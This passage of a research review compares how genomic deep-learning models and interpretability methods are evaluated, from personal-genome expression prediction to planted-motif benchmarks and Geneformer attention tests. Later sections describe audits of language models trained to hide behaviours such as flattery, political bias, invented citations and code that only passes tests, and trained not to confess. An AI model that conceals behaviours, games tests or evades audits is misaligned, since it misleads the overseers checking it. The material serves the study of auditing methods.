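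where each g records whether a person carries a particular variant and each β is a weight learned from other people's data. Sasse and colleagues had PrediXcan equations for 1,570 genes. The average correlation on these was 0.26 for PrediXcan and 0.02 for Enformer, and none of PrediXcan's significant correlations was negative.

The comparison favours PrediXcan because it was trained on the effects of the same variants in other people. PrediXcan also can't make predictions for a variant or gene missing from its training data, which is the main reason for building models like Enformer. But its results show that there was something in the DNA for Enformer to find.

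### How a high score hides the failure

A model can score well across genes and badly across people because genes differ from one another far more than people do. Suppose the average activity of genes has a standard deviation of 2 units, and people vary around each gene's average with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a researcher pools all the measurements, their variance is 2² + 0.2² = 4.04. A model that predicts each gene's average for everyone then has a pooled correlation of

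2 / √4.04 = 0.995.

Within a gene, its prediction never changes, so it explains none of the differences between people.

| What the model predicts | Correlation on pooled data | Correlation within a gene |
|---|---|---|
| Each gene's average, plus every personal difference | 1.000 | 1 |
| Each gene's average only | 0.995 | 0 |
| Each gene's average, with every personal difference reversed | 0.980 | −1 |

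A model that gets the direction wrong for every person scores only 0.02 lower on the pooled data. Someone who saw only that score would have no reason to distrust the effect the model assigns to a single variant.

The same thing happens with deliberate mutations. Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues (2026), in *BEND 2.0*, tested genomic models on experiments that measured single and double mutations in the same stretch of DNA. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the effects of two mutations alone and Δ₁₂ is their effect together, the interaction between them is

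I = Δ₁₂ − (Δ₁ + Δ₂).

The larger version of NTv3, the model family that Zhou and colleagues audited, predicted the effects of double mutations with a correlation of 0.500, but the interactions between those mutations with a correlation of only 0.046. Removing the predicted interactions lowered the correlation for double mutations only to 0.493. Noisy data explain some of the poor result on interactions, because repeated measurements of them had a correlation of just 0.171 with each other. Still, a respectable score on double mutations is not evidence that a model has learned how mutations combine.

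Differences in a mutation's effect between cell types are also harder to predict than its average effect across them. For mutations measured in both a liver and a leukaemia cell line, the correlation between AlphaGenome's predictions and the measurements was 0.532 for the average effect and 0.398 for the difference between the two lines.

The gap is even wider for models trained only to fill in hidden DNA letters. One of them, Evo2, recovered 55.2% of the original letters in the sequences from a reporter experiment, but its scores for changes to those letters had a correlation of only 0.045 with the measured effects. A model that can guess which letter belongs at a position evidently can't always predict the effect of changing it.

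### Finding the variants with the wrong sign

Sasse and colleagues used in silico mutagenesis to trace Enformer's errors to particular variants. They approximated its prediction for each person by a sum,

prediction ≈ reference prediction + Σⱼ aⱼgⱼ,

where aⱼ is the mutagenesis score of variant j and gⱼ is the share of the person's two copies of the DNA that carry it. The approximation was reasonable for 95% of the genes they examined, so the scores described Enformer faithfully.

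In 32% of 256 genes, a single "driver" variant dominated the predicted differences between people, and in 85%, five or fewer drivers did. Sasse and colleagues then compared the sign of each driver's score with the direction of its association with measured activity. The signs generally agreed in genes that Enformer predicted correctly, but almost all the drivers had the wrong sign in genes that it predicted backwards.

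One variant with the wrong sign can make the correlation for a whole gene negative if no other variant matters much. For example, if Enformer scores a variant at +0.3 when it actually lowers activity by 0.3, the prediction moves the wrong way for everyone who carries that variant. The gene *GSTM3*, which had two common drivers with the wrong sign, had a correlation of −0.49.

An association can also mislead about the direction of an effect, because people inherit neighbouring variants together, so an inactive variant can reflect its neighbour's effect. Sasse and colleagues therefore repeated the main test on 184 genes where statistical analysis had already identified the causal variant. Enformer still predicted the wrong direction for 80 of them.

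For another gene, *DDX11*, Enformer's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with measured expression across people. They depended on one variant, which statistical analysis had independently identified as causal. The mutagenesis map suggested a mechanism, in which the variant extends a motif that represses the gene. A paper that showed only this map would be very persuasive. But the maps for *DDX11* and *GSTM3* were both right about the model, and the difference between them became visible only when Sasse and colleagues compared the predictions with measurements from people. The maps themselves contained one warning sign, which was that most drivers were isolated high-scoring letters that did not belong to any coherent motif.

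Huang and colleagues found that the four models' correlations across people often differed in sign. For the gene *SNHG5*, three were negative and one was positive. The strength of each gene's correlation was more consistent between models, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the models identify which variants matter but not the direction of their effects.

A model's predictions can correlate strongly with a gene's expression even if the model has learned little about which variants matter. If one common variant accounts for most of the variation in a gene's expression, any model that gives it a nonzero weight will have the same correlation, apart from the sign. To account for this, Sasse and colleagues assigned random weights to all of each gene's variants, repeated this 50 times, and tested whether Enformer's correlation was stronger than the random ones. It was stronger for 598 genes,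 so Enformer does contain some information about which variants matter. The correlation had the right sign for 67% of those genes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Larger models and personal training data

Avsec and colleagues did not test AlphaGenome on personal genomes in their 2026 paper, and they acknowledge that such models are known to be weak at predicting from them. They did test it on single variants with well-established effects. AlphaGenome separated variants that raise a gene's activity from those that lower it with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Borzoi, the best earlier model.

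Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, ran the missing test on 300 genes in up to 50 tissues. The correlation across people between AlphaGenome's predictions and measured expression was positive for 2,459 combinations of gene and tissue and negative for 971. AlphaGenome therefore got the direction right in 72% of combinations, compared with 45% for Enformer. For one gene in lung tissue, the correlation rose from −0.81 with Enformer to 0.82 with AlphaGenome. This is a real improvement for a model that had never seen a personal genome, but AlphaGenome still did worse overall than simple methods trained on data from individual people.

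An obvious remedy is to train the models on some personal genomes. The reference genome contains only one version of each gene, so a model trained on it gets no examples of two versions behaving differently. Four groups published results of training on personal genomes in 2026.

Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*, trained Enformer further on pairs of people. For a gene whose measured activity is zᵢ in one person and zⱼ in another, the loss was

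[(predicted zᵢ − predicted zⱼ) − (zᵢ − zⱼ)]².

Anything the two people share cancels out, so the model can't reduce this loss by predicting the gene's average. With this loss, the correlation for new people on the genes used in training rose from 0.06 to 0.28. Training on one person at a time gave 0.23.

*Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* (Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard, 2026) also retrained Enformer, using blood samples from 670 people. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* (Spiro, Tu and colleagues, 2026) built a much smaller network that separately predicts a gene's average expression and each person's deviation from it. *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models* (Li, Luo and Huang, 2026) kept several large models fixed and trained a small network on their internal activations, with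 data from only 50 people.

| Study | New people, genes used in training | New people, new genes |
|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | 0.28, slightly better than or level with linear models | No better than untrained-on-people Enformer |
| Drusinsky and colleagues | About level with linear models | About the same as the original Enformer |
| Spiro and colleagues | About level with linear models | Did not generalise |
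| Li and colleagues | 0.19 for the best version, about level with linear models | Close to zero |

The agreement is striking, given how different the networks were. Training on data from individual people largely corrected the signs. In the study by Drusinsky and colleagues, the share of Enformer's larger variant scores with the same sign as a linear model's rose from 60.2% to 97.4% after the training. None of this improvement carried over to genes left out of the training.

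The models seem to have learned which variants to weight and by how much, as PrediXcan does, without learning a rule for what variants do. Rastogi and colleagues could freeze most of Enformer's layers during training with little loss of performance, so the improvement came mainly from the last step between the internal activations and the output. When they trained only on people of European ancestry and tested on Yoruba people from Nigeria, the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.17. Rastogi and colleagues think this happened mainly because the model identified causal variants poorly, since variants it hadn't seen in training explained only part of the fall. Spiro and colleagues found that adding more genes to the training made predictions for the original genes worse, whereas more examples should have helped if the model had been learning a general rule.

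Adding more people doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues increased the number from 50 to 250, and the correlation for new genes stayed close to zero. Nagai and colleagues suggest that human variation contains too little information. Natural selection removes many harmful variants, and people inherit the remaining ones in blocks, so personal genomes are all close to the reference and differ from it in correlated ways.

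After training on personal genomes, the network of Spiro and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of differences in *GSTM3* expression between people. Mutagenesis near the causal variant now showed that the variant disrupts a repressive motif matching the transcription factor HLF. Neither Enformer nor the same network without personal training had shown this motif. Yet the retrained network failed on genes it hadn't trained on. An attribution that shows a plausible mechanism at one training gene is therefore poor evidence that the model applies the mechanism elsewhere.

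Li and colleagues gave their network each person's measured ATAC-seq signal, which shows which parts of the DNA are open, along with the DNA itself. The average correlation on new genes rose from −0.003 to 0.129, but adding up the ATAC-seq signal around each gene, with no network, gave 0.140. The improvement came from the measurement, so at least part of what the models lack is the ability to predict which parts of a person's DNA are open. Spiro and colleagues trained their network to predict DNA methylation, a chemical mark on the DNA, instead of gene activity. With 100,000 training regions, its predictions for new regions improved. Generalisation is therefore possible when the quantity is simpler and the training sequences are more varied.

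### Three kinds of shift

A model that works on its training data can fail when it is used on different data. Nagai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change between the two, called distribution shifts.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between input and output stays the same, as with new genetic variants or, more extremely, artificial DNA designed on a computer. In label shift, as Nagai and colleagues use the term, a different experiment, with its own noise and distortions, measures the same biology. (In machine learning generally, the term more often means a change in how common each label is.) In concept shift, the relationship itself changes, as when a model trained on liver cells has to make predictions about neurons, where the same DNA behaves differently.

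| Shift | Example in genomics | Example for a deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Variants absent from the training data | Conversations in a new language |
| Label | Training on ATAC-seq, testing on a reporter assay | Training on human labels, testing on an AI judge's labels |
| Concept | A different type of cell | A later version of the language model, where the same activations lead to different answers |

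These shifts call for different responses. More varied training examples can help with covariate shift but not with label shift, where a low score may reflect the new measurement rather than the model. After a concept shift, an explanation that used to be right may now be wrong.

Personal genomes are a tiny covariate shift, because Li and colleagues estimate that only about 0.01% of positions differ between people. The models still failed on them, so how unusual an input looks is a poor guide to how hard the prediction is. This is especially true when the question also changes, as it did here from comparing genes to comparing versions of one gene.

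Some models do pass a test that combines new genes with a new experiment. Bjerregaard and colleagues studied splicing, the process in which a cell cuts sections out of an RNA copy and joins the rest. They used what amounts to a linear probe on a frozen genomic model. If φ(x) is the model's internal activation for sequence x, and δ is a mutation, the probe predicts

effect of δ = w·[φ(x + δ) − φ(x)].

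They fitted w on an experiment with about 590,000 mutations in 466 genes. On genes left out of the fitting, the probe reached a correlation of 0.650 using AlphaGenome's activations and 0.564 using NTv3's. The same probe on a copy of NTv3 with random weights reached only 0.144. Both probes also kept much of their accuracy on 4,618 mutations in 88 other genes, measured with a different laboratory method.

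Unlike the personal-genome data, these training data consist of deliberate mutations. Nagai and colleagues argue that models need such data to learn causal rules, and this result fits their argument. But splicing may also be easier to predict than gene activity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

### Predicting interventions on a language model

Researchers can run the same kind of test on an explanation of a language model. They stop revising the explanation, choose interventions that weren't used to find it, predict each outcome from the explanation, and then run the interventions. The personal-genome results suggest how to score the predictions.

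Pooling everything would be a mistake here too. Suppose a researcher ablates every attention head in a model on many prompts. The heads' average effects have a standard deviation of 1, and the effect of any one head varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. A plain list of the average effects, which explains nothing, would then have a correlation of

1 / √(1 + 0.3²) = 0.96

with the individual measurements. A good explanation has to beat this list by predicting when a head matters. The account of how GPT-2 completes the sentence about John and Mary makes such predictions. If certain heads detect that "John" appears twice, ablating them should have much less effect on a sentence where each name appears once. The researcher can test this separately for each head, just as Huang and colleagues tested each gene separately.

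The score should also include whether the predicted sign of an effect is correct. Researchers often rank components by the size of their effect alone, which would have made Enformer look much better than it was. If developers relied on an explanation with the wrong sign to steer a model towards honesty, they could make it less honest, which would be worse than having no explanation. This is a realistic concern, because one attention head in Zhang and Nanda's experiments appeared to help or to hurt depending on how they corrupted the prompt.

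If the explanation covers several components, the researcher should test how their effects combine and score predictions of the interaction separately. An explanation that just adds up the effects of individual heads will be wrong about heads that compensate for each other when one is removed. As with double mutations, these errors will barely affect the overall score if the effects of most pairs are additive.

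### Sparse-autoencoder probes under covariate shift

Kantamneni and colleagues made a comparison much like the PrediXcan one, between probes on sparse-autoencoder features and logistic regression on ordinary activations. The autoencoder probes often did worse under covariate shift, when the test text differed from the training text. This is surprising, because features that correspond to real concepts should keep working when the text changes. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight tasks in the usual way and tested each on 300 altered examples. In three tasks they changed the language of the text. In three others they altered the names, or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. For the remaining two, they used an existing collection of unusually hard examples for judging grammar and logical entailment.

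They looked for the reason in three of the tasks. Each autoencoder probe used eight features, which a language model described from the texts that activate them. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, one feature responded to mentions of living rooms, while another responded to objects and materials used in scientific experiments. A second language model ranked the features by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant one raised the AUROC on altered text by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for the entailment task, so irrelevant features were part of the problem. A researcher who tested only on English sentences could have missed this problem, because the probe was readable and its top feature made sense.

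The study is a limited test of explanations because it measures how well features classify text. A feature could classify text poorly and still describe part of the model's computation. To test that, a researcher would have to change the feature and predict the effect on the model's output.

Kantamneni and colleagues usually chose among probes using validation data, and this method is as useful as their result. If they had trained probes on many autoencoders and reported whichever did best on the test set, chance alone would have favoured the autoencoders. Suppose 20 probes are equally good and their measured AUROCs vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 20 will appear about 0.019 better than it is. Under covariate shift, the usual validation data are a poor basis for choosing a probe because they don't resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared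 logistic regression with one type of autoencoder probe. Developers deploying a probe are in the same position, because they have to choose it before they know what kind of conversation it will fail on.

### What counts as new

Whether a test is new depends on what the researcher used to build the explanation, not on what the language model saw in training. A model may have read a test sentence many times, and the sentence can still be a fair test of a circuit that a researcher found with other sentences. (If the model has memorised the answer, though, it may produce it by a different route.)

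The genomic results suggest a rough scale of difficulty.

| What is new | Genomic test | Test of the circuit for completing names |
|---|---|---|
| The combination of familiar parts | New people, genes used in training | New names in the same sentence template |
| The background | People from another population | New templates or another language |
| The place where the rule has to apply | Genes left out of training | A different task that should use the same heads |
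| The kind of change | Double mutations after studying single ones | Ablating two heads after studying one at a time |

Tests in the top row are the easiest to produce, and an explanation can pass any number of them without being general. All four retrained genomic models succeeded on new people and failed on new genes. The experiment on names by Makelov and colleagues qualifies for the second row. Their experiment on facts reused the pairs from the fitting, so it doesn't qualify for even the top row.

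Random splits usually produce tests from the top row. Bjerregaard and colleagues avoid this by putting all examples from one gene, regulatory element or family of similar sequences on the same side of the split. Researchers could group prompts by template, by source dataset and by the language model that wrote them. A thousand prompts from one template would then count as one group, and researchers would have to report how well the explanation works on templates it was not built from.

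New tests must also be relevant to the claim. Replacing a model's activations with random numbers is a new intervention, but hardly any explanation predicts what should happen, so the result is rarely evidence for or against one. Tests are most informative when two plausible explanations predict different outcomes.

### Who should hold the test set

Language-model researchers can run a new intervention in seconds, so they never need to run out of tests, and they can't blame a poor score on laboratory noise. But they can just as easily adjust an explanation each time it fails an intervention and then test it again. After enough rounds, they have fitted the explanation to interventions that were supposed to be unseen.

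The simplest protection is for the researcher to publish the explanation, and a rule for turning it into predictions, before anyone chooses the test interventions. In exploratory research, it may be enough for the same team to choose the interventions at random, provided they report every result. If a developer cites the explanation as a reason to release a model, someone without a stake in the release should choose the tests. Outsiders usually can't access a commercial model's activations, but they could specify the prompts and interventions after the developer has committed to its predictions, and the developer could run the tests under supervision.

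Protein researchers have run something similar for decades. In the CASP competition, entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Nagai and colleagues name CASP as a model for regulatory genomics, which still has no benchmark of comparable scope. They want future benchmarks to rely on measured perturbations. A language-model version would need new interventions each round, because developers could train on the old ones, deliberately or not. It would also need a limit on entries, because a team that submits 20 versions and keeps the best gains the same false advantage as one that picks the best of 20 probes on the test set.

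Even a carefully guarded test applies only to the model researchers ran it on. Developers update language models often, and further training can change what the same activations lead to (a concept shift). Researchers would have to repeat the test after each update, with interventions that neither the explanation nor the new training had used.

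## Tests with a planted answer

A held-out intervention can show that an explanation is wrong, but it doesn't supply the right one. Researchers can instead build a known mechanism or behaviour into the data or the model, then check whether an interpretability method finds it. Genomics researchers plant motifs in synthetic DNA, and AI safety researchers train language models to hide something.

### Motifs in synthetic DNA

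Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on a simple test with planted motifs. They generated random sequences of 200 letters, drawing A and T with probability 0.3 each and C and G with probability 0.2 each, and inserted up to three copies of the motifs of two proteins. In benchmarks like this, the researcher trains a network to predict a label that depends on the motifs, then checks whether the letters with the highest attribution scores lie inside them.

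Other benchmarks test whether a method can find motifs that work together. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions*, a paper on one such method, describes a test on random sequences with motifs of the transcription factors ELF1 and SIX5. Only sequences with motifs of both factors counted as positive, and the network classified every held-out sequence correctly. *A self-attention model for inferring cooperativity between regulatory features* also reports perfect classification in a similar test, and every significant interaction its method found involved the two planted factors.

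Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, gave a newer version of the second method a harder task. In one dataset, 25 factors formed 60 interacting pairs. Each positive sequence of 300 letters contained three of these pairs, with the two motifs of a pair 8 to 15 letters apart. Each negative sequence contained one to three motifs from the same pool, at least 40 letters from each other. The method looks for motifs that the network's attention layer links unusually strongly. Jabeen and Ben-Hur scored the pairs it reported by F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported pairs that are real) and recall R (the share of real pairs that it reports):

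F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The basic network classified sequences with an AUROC of 0.88, but the F1 for recovering the 60 planted interactions was only 0.33. A method that reported 60 pairs and got 20 right would have the same F1. So would someone who knew which 25 factors were present and reported all 300 possible pairs, with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, although the method had the harder task of identifying the factors as well. Adding a recurrent layer raised the AUROC to 0.96 but the F1 only to 0.36. Perfect recovery of one planted pair was therefore a poor guide to how the approach would do with 60, even though the background was still random DNA.

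### What random backgrounds leave out

Random DNA has none of the composition shortcuts found in the genome. Majdandzic and colleagues planted motifs of five factors, including SP1, in 20,000 synthetic sequences in which all four letters were equally common. The SP1 motifs in these sequences aren't surrounded by GC-rich DNA, so a network has little except the motif to use. In the genome they often are, and in the audit by Zhou and colleagues the attributions for SP1 almost never overlapped the known sites. A method can therefore pass the synthetic test and still fail on real DNA.

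Real DNA also contains decoys, which are motifs that have no effect where they occur. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) kept these decoys in the simulated data for *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*. For the positive examples, they took 400-letter stretches of open DNA from a cell line, located motifs with standard software, shuffled the sequence, and put each motif back in its original position. For the negative examples, they took motifs from DNA that was open only in other kinds of cell and inserted them into shuffled positive sequences to match GC content. A network then had to learn from the positions and combinations of motifs. The better of their two networks reached AUROCs of about 0.80 to 0.85, well below the perfect scores on simple data.

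This changed which methods looked good. GradCAM, a method from computer vision, gives each pattern detector k in a layer a single weight, the average of its gradient over all positions:

weight(k) = average over i of ∂f/∂A(i, k),

where A(i, k) is the detector's activation at position i. Suppose a detector responds equally strongly to a motif at the centre of a sequence and to a copy at the edge, and only the central copy affects the prediction. The gradients are 1 and 0, the average is 0.5, and GradCAM scores both copies 0.5. Multiplying each gradient by its own activation would correctly give 1 and 0.

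A variant of GradCAM had done well in an earlier benchmark with one short motif planted at random positions. In that benchmark, a single detector could probably recognise the whole motif, and its position didn't matter, so the averaging did no harm. On the realistic data, GradCAM methods did poorly, especially in the network with shorter detectors. DeepLIFT generally did best, followed by in silico mutagenesis. Integrated gradients was sometimes worse than plain gradient times input, probably because its path from the reference to the sequence passes through mixtures of letters absent from the network's training data.

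Even a planted motif isn't a completely reliable answer. *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks* notes that motifs also arise by chance in random DNA but are counted as absent there. A particular six-letter word turns up on one strand of a 200-letter random sequence about 5% of the time. The network also may not use a planted motif, so a faithful method can score lower for correctly showing that the network ignored it. Prakash and colleagues suggest this may be one reason in silico mutagenesis came second.

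The way a test is scored can also hide errors. Prakash and colleagues ranked letters by the size of their attribution scores and ignored the sign. But *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) shows a network for which integrated gradients, a version of DeepLIFT and in silico mutagenesis disagreed even about the sign of true motifs.

### Networks that follow a known algorithm

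Researchers can know what the network itself computes by building it from a program. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, does this for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled network, an early layer marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head then averages these values. A method for finding circuits should identify this head and its input, and ablating the head should remove the running fraction.

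Compiled networks are the closest equivalent to random DNA with a planted motif, because they contain almost nothing except the planted algorithm. Their weights are mostly zeros, and each variable has its own place in the activations. Trained networks pack many variables into the same space, so a method that works on a compiled network may fail on a trained one. The reverse can also happen, for instance if a method relies on statistical patterns that only training produces.

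InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, comes closer to natural networks. Its developers trained each network by gradient descent to match a known algorithm under intervention. They swapped an activation between two inputs, made the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and trained the network until the outputs agreed. They also trained components outside the planned circuit to have no effect on the output. This makes the answer much clearer but suppresses the backup components that complicate ablation in ordinary models. A good score on InterpBench is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle backup components.

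### Audits of models that hide a behaviour

In larger language models, researchers usually plant a behaviour rather than an algorithm. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour then tries to discover it. In one 2025 audit, three of four human teams found the planted objective.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit many times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that revealed nothing or by using KTO, a method that also penalises confessions.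 Combining the two ways of teaching with the two ways of preventing confession gave four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

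| Tool in addition to chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools used only the model's text. The five tools that used activations were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into predicted words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The next table gives the average effect of these five tools compared with chat alone.

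| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Roughly none |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

On average, interpretability tools beat chat alone only on the easiest group of models, and even there the best text-based tools did better. Results varied between tools. Steering towards honesty made results worse, while activation oracles and the other kind of steering each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. In one group of models, the auditor detected opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two text-based tools.

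The auditor was part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often left useful tools unused, followed false leads from noisy ones, or failed to turn a relevant clue into the right guess. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. Sparse autoencoders showed features related to competitive programming, but the auditor still asked generic questions about coding. A stronger auditor might therefore benefit more from the same tools.

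The scoring also favours the auditor, because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. In an audit of a real model, each wrong guess takes time to investigate, and there may be nothing to find. Including ordinary models in the test, much as synthetic DNA benchmarks include negative sequences, would show how often a tool leads the auditor to report a behaviour that isn't there. False leads were a problem here, because models steered towards honesty often claimed to be misaligned in ways they weren't.

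### Traces of the training

Training a model to hide a behaviour can leave traces that are easier to detect than the behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models with planted facts, habits or secrets. For each one, it compares the activations before and after the planting on 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the plant. At position j, the average difference is

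δ(j) = average of [h_after(j) − h_before(j)].

The first five positions of this difference were enough to reveal the subject of the training. If the training had changed only the planted behaviour, the difference should have carried little information about it. When the researchers added the difference to the activations of a model that had learned false facts about baking, and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cake. An AI agent with access to such results identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models, and scored over 30 times higher on the details.

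Most of the trace seems to come from overfitting. Every training example had the same subject, so the model could reduce its error by always favouring that subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the planted behaviour less well.

Text-based tools can use similar traces. In *AuditBench*, text completion worked best on models trained on documents, where it found up to 86.6% of the behaviours, probably because it prompts the model to write more text like those documents. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When it had to write the user's next message, it invented users who worked there, like those in its training conversations. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and KTO, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

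A model trained on a single subject resembles random DNA with one motif, because what was planted is almost the only thing that stands out. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted habits in language models against a realistic background, roughly as Prakash and colleagues had done for DNA. The three habits were harmless: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. In the realistic version, they repeated a stage of a model's original training with some of the data altered to fit the habit. They compared this with six common ways of adding a habit after training. They also had some of the resulting models generate conversations, and trained fresh models on those.

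A weaker habit would be harder to find for that reason alone, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions showed the habit about equally often. Nearly all the rates were within 6 percentage points of the realistic version's. The versions still differed greatly in how easily activation oracles, steering and two kinds of lens found the habit. The realistic versions were often among the hardest to read, and the models trained on another model's conversations were generally much harder still. Sparse autoencoders gave too little signal to include in the main comparison. A tool's score therefore depends heavily on how the behaviour was planted, although the ranking may differ in larger models, since these had only about a billion parameters.

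### From planted to natural cases

The argument for planted tests is that researchers know the answer and the method finds it, so the method will also find natural cases. Researchers fully know the answer only for networks such as Tracr's, where they specified the computation. With synthetic DNA they know what they put in the data, and in an audit they know what the model does, but they don't know how the network produces its output in either case.

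The second step is often ambiguous, because a correct guess doesn't show what the tool detected. Suppose a tool detects either the cause of a behaviour or only traces of the training, and researchers test it on a narrowly trained model. If it would pass with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, passing multiplies the odds that it detects causes by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If researchers remove the traces and the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.1, passing multiplies the odds by 7. The harder test is much more informative, even though a tool that detects causes is more likely to fail it than the easier one.

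The third step assumes that natural cases resemble planted ones in whatever the method relies on. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected unexpected answers from language models, mostly to real user requests, and edited the prompts to find their causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. They then gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15.

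Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders (which describe activations in words) had all helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. Here none of them improved on reading the conversation alone. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted secret stands out because it appears in the activations but nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, and the predictor needs the connection between that cause and the behaviour. Such a connection appeared in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

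The results for planted and natural behaviours are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. An auditor has to discover an unknown behaviour, while these predictors already knew the behaviour and had to judge a possible cause. The test also excluded steering and activation patching, because intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment itself. It covered only causes that someone can find by editing a prompt, and a capable reader may need little help with those. A fairer comparison would give the same tools the same task on planted and natural behaviours of similar difficulty.

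Failure on a planted test can be more informative than success. If a tool can't find a behaviour that training has made unusually obvious, there is little reason to expect it to find a subtle one. Success should count for more when the tool finds behaviours planted in several ways, including some that its developers didn't use while building it. Sheshadri and colleagues also recommend testing on varied kinds of training, because nobody knows which kind produces models most like a future one whose problem wasn't planted.

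Accidents in training could supply better test cases. In one published example, a language model answered an English prompt in Russian, and researchers traced this to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Developers can check the cause in the data, even though nobody planted the behaviour. A collection of such accidents would still need a baseline showing how often the cause can be guessed without the tool. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases, including this one, in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped to explain a model's behaviour. They found that Claude Opus could guess the cause each time from a description of the behaviour alone.

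## Language-model tools tested on models of the cell

Researchers can test an interpretability tool by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether the tool finds it. In cell biology, they can check the tool against experimental results instead. Biologists have silenced thousands of genes, usually one per cell, and measured how the other genes responded. Several groups now use these measurements to check what interpretability tools developed for language models find inside networks trained on cells and DNA.

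### Geneformer and scGPT

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of thousands of genes in individual cells. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on these counts from about 30 million and 33 million cells, respectively. Each gene serves as a word, and the models learn to predict some of a cell's genes from the others. Geneformer receives the genes ordered from most to least active, while scGPT receives each gene with its activity level. The version of Geneformer discussed here has 316 million parameters and 18 layers of 18 attention heads each, or 324 heads in total.

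The training data does not specify which genes regulate which. Both models' developers nevertheless suggested that users could read gene networks from the attention weights, on the reasoning that if a model attends strongly from gene A to gene B, it has learned that A regulates B.

### Attention weights and gene networks

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this idea against a large CRISPR interference screen in K562 leukaemia cells. For each of 280 silenced genes, the test ranks 1,999 other genes by how strongly Geneformer's attention links them to the silenced one. A good ranking puts the genes whose activity really changed near the top. The main test used layer 13, which Kendiukhov had chosen beforehand on separate brain data. For comparison, the same genes can be ranked by simple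 properties that require no model. (The figures for single properties come from 151 of the silenced genes.)

| What ranks the genes | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention link to the silenced gene | 0.70 |
| Correlation with the silenced gene's activity | 0.70 |
| Share of cells in which the gene goes undetected | 0.81 |
| The gene's average activity | 0.84 |
| How much the gene's activity varies between cells | 0.88 |
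| The last three combined | 0.895 |

The last four rankings ignore which gene the biologists silenced, so they are the same for every knockdown. They do well because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. Suppose 56 of 2,000 genes respond to each knockdown, and 50 of the 56 always come from the same 300 highly variable genes. Ranking those 300 first, in random order, gives an AUROC of 0.88 without any information about regulation. Genomic models that predict the same average activity of a gene for every person get high pooled scores in much the same way.

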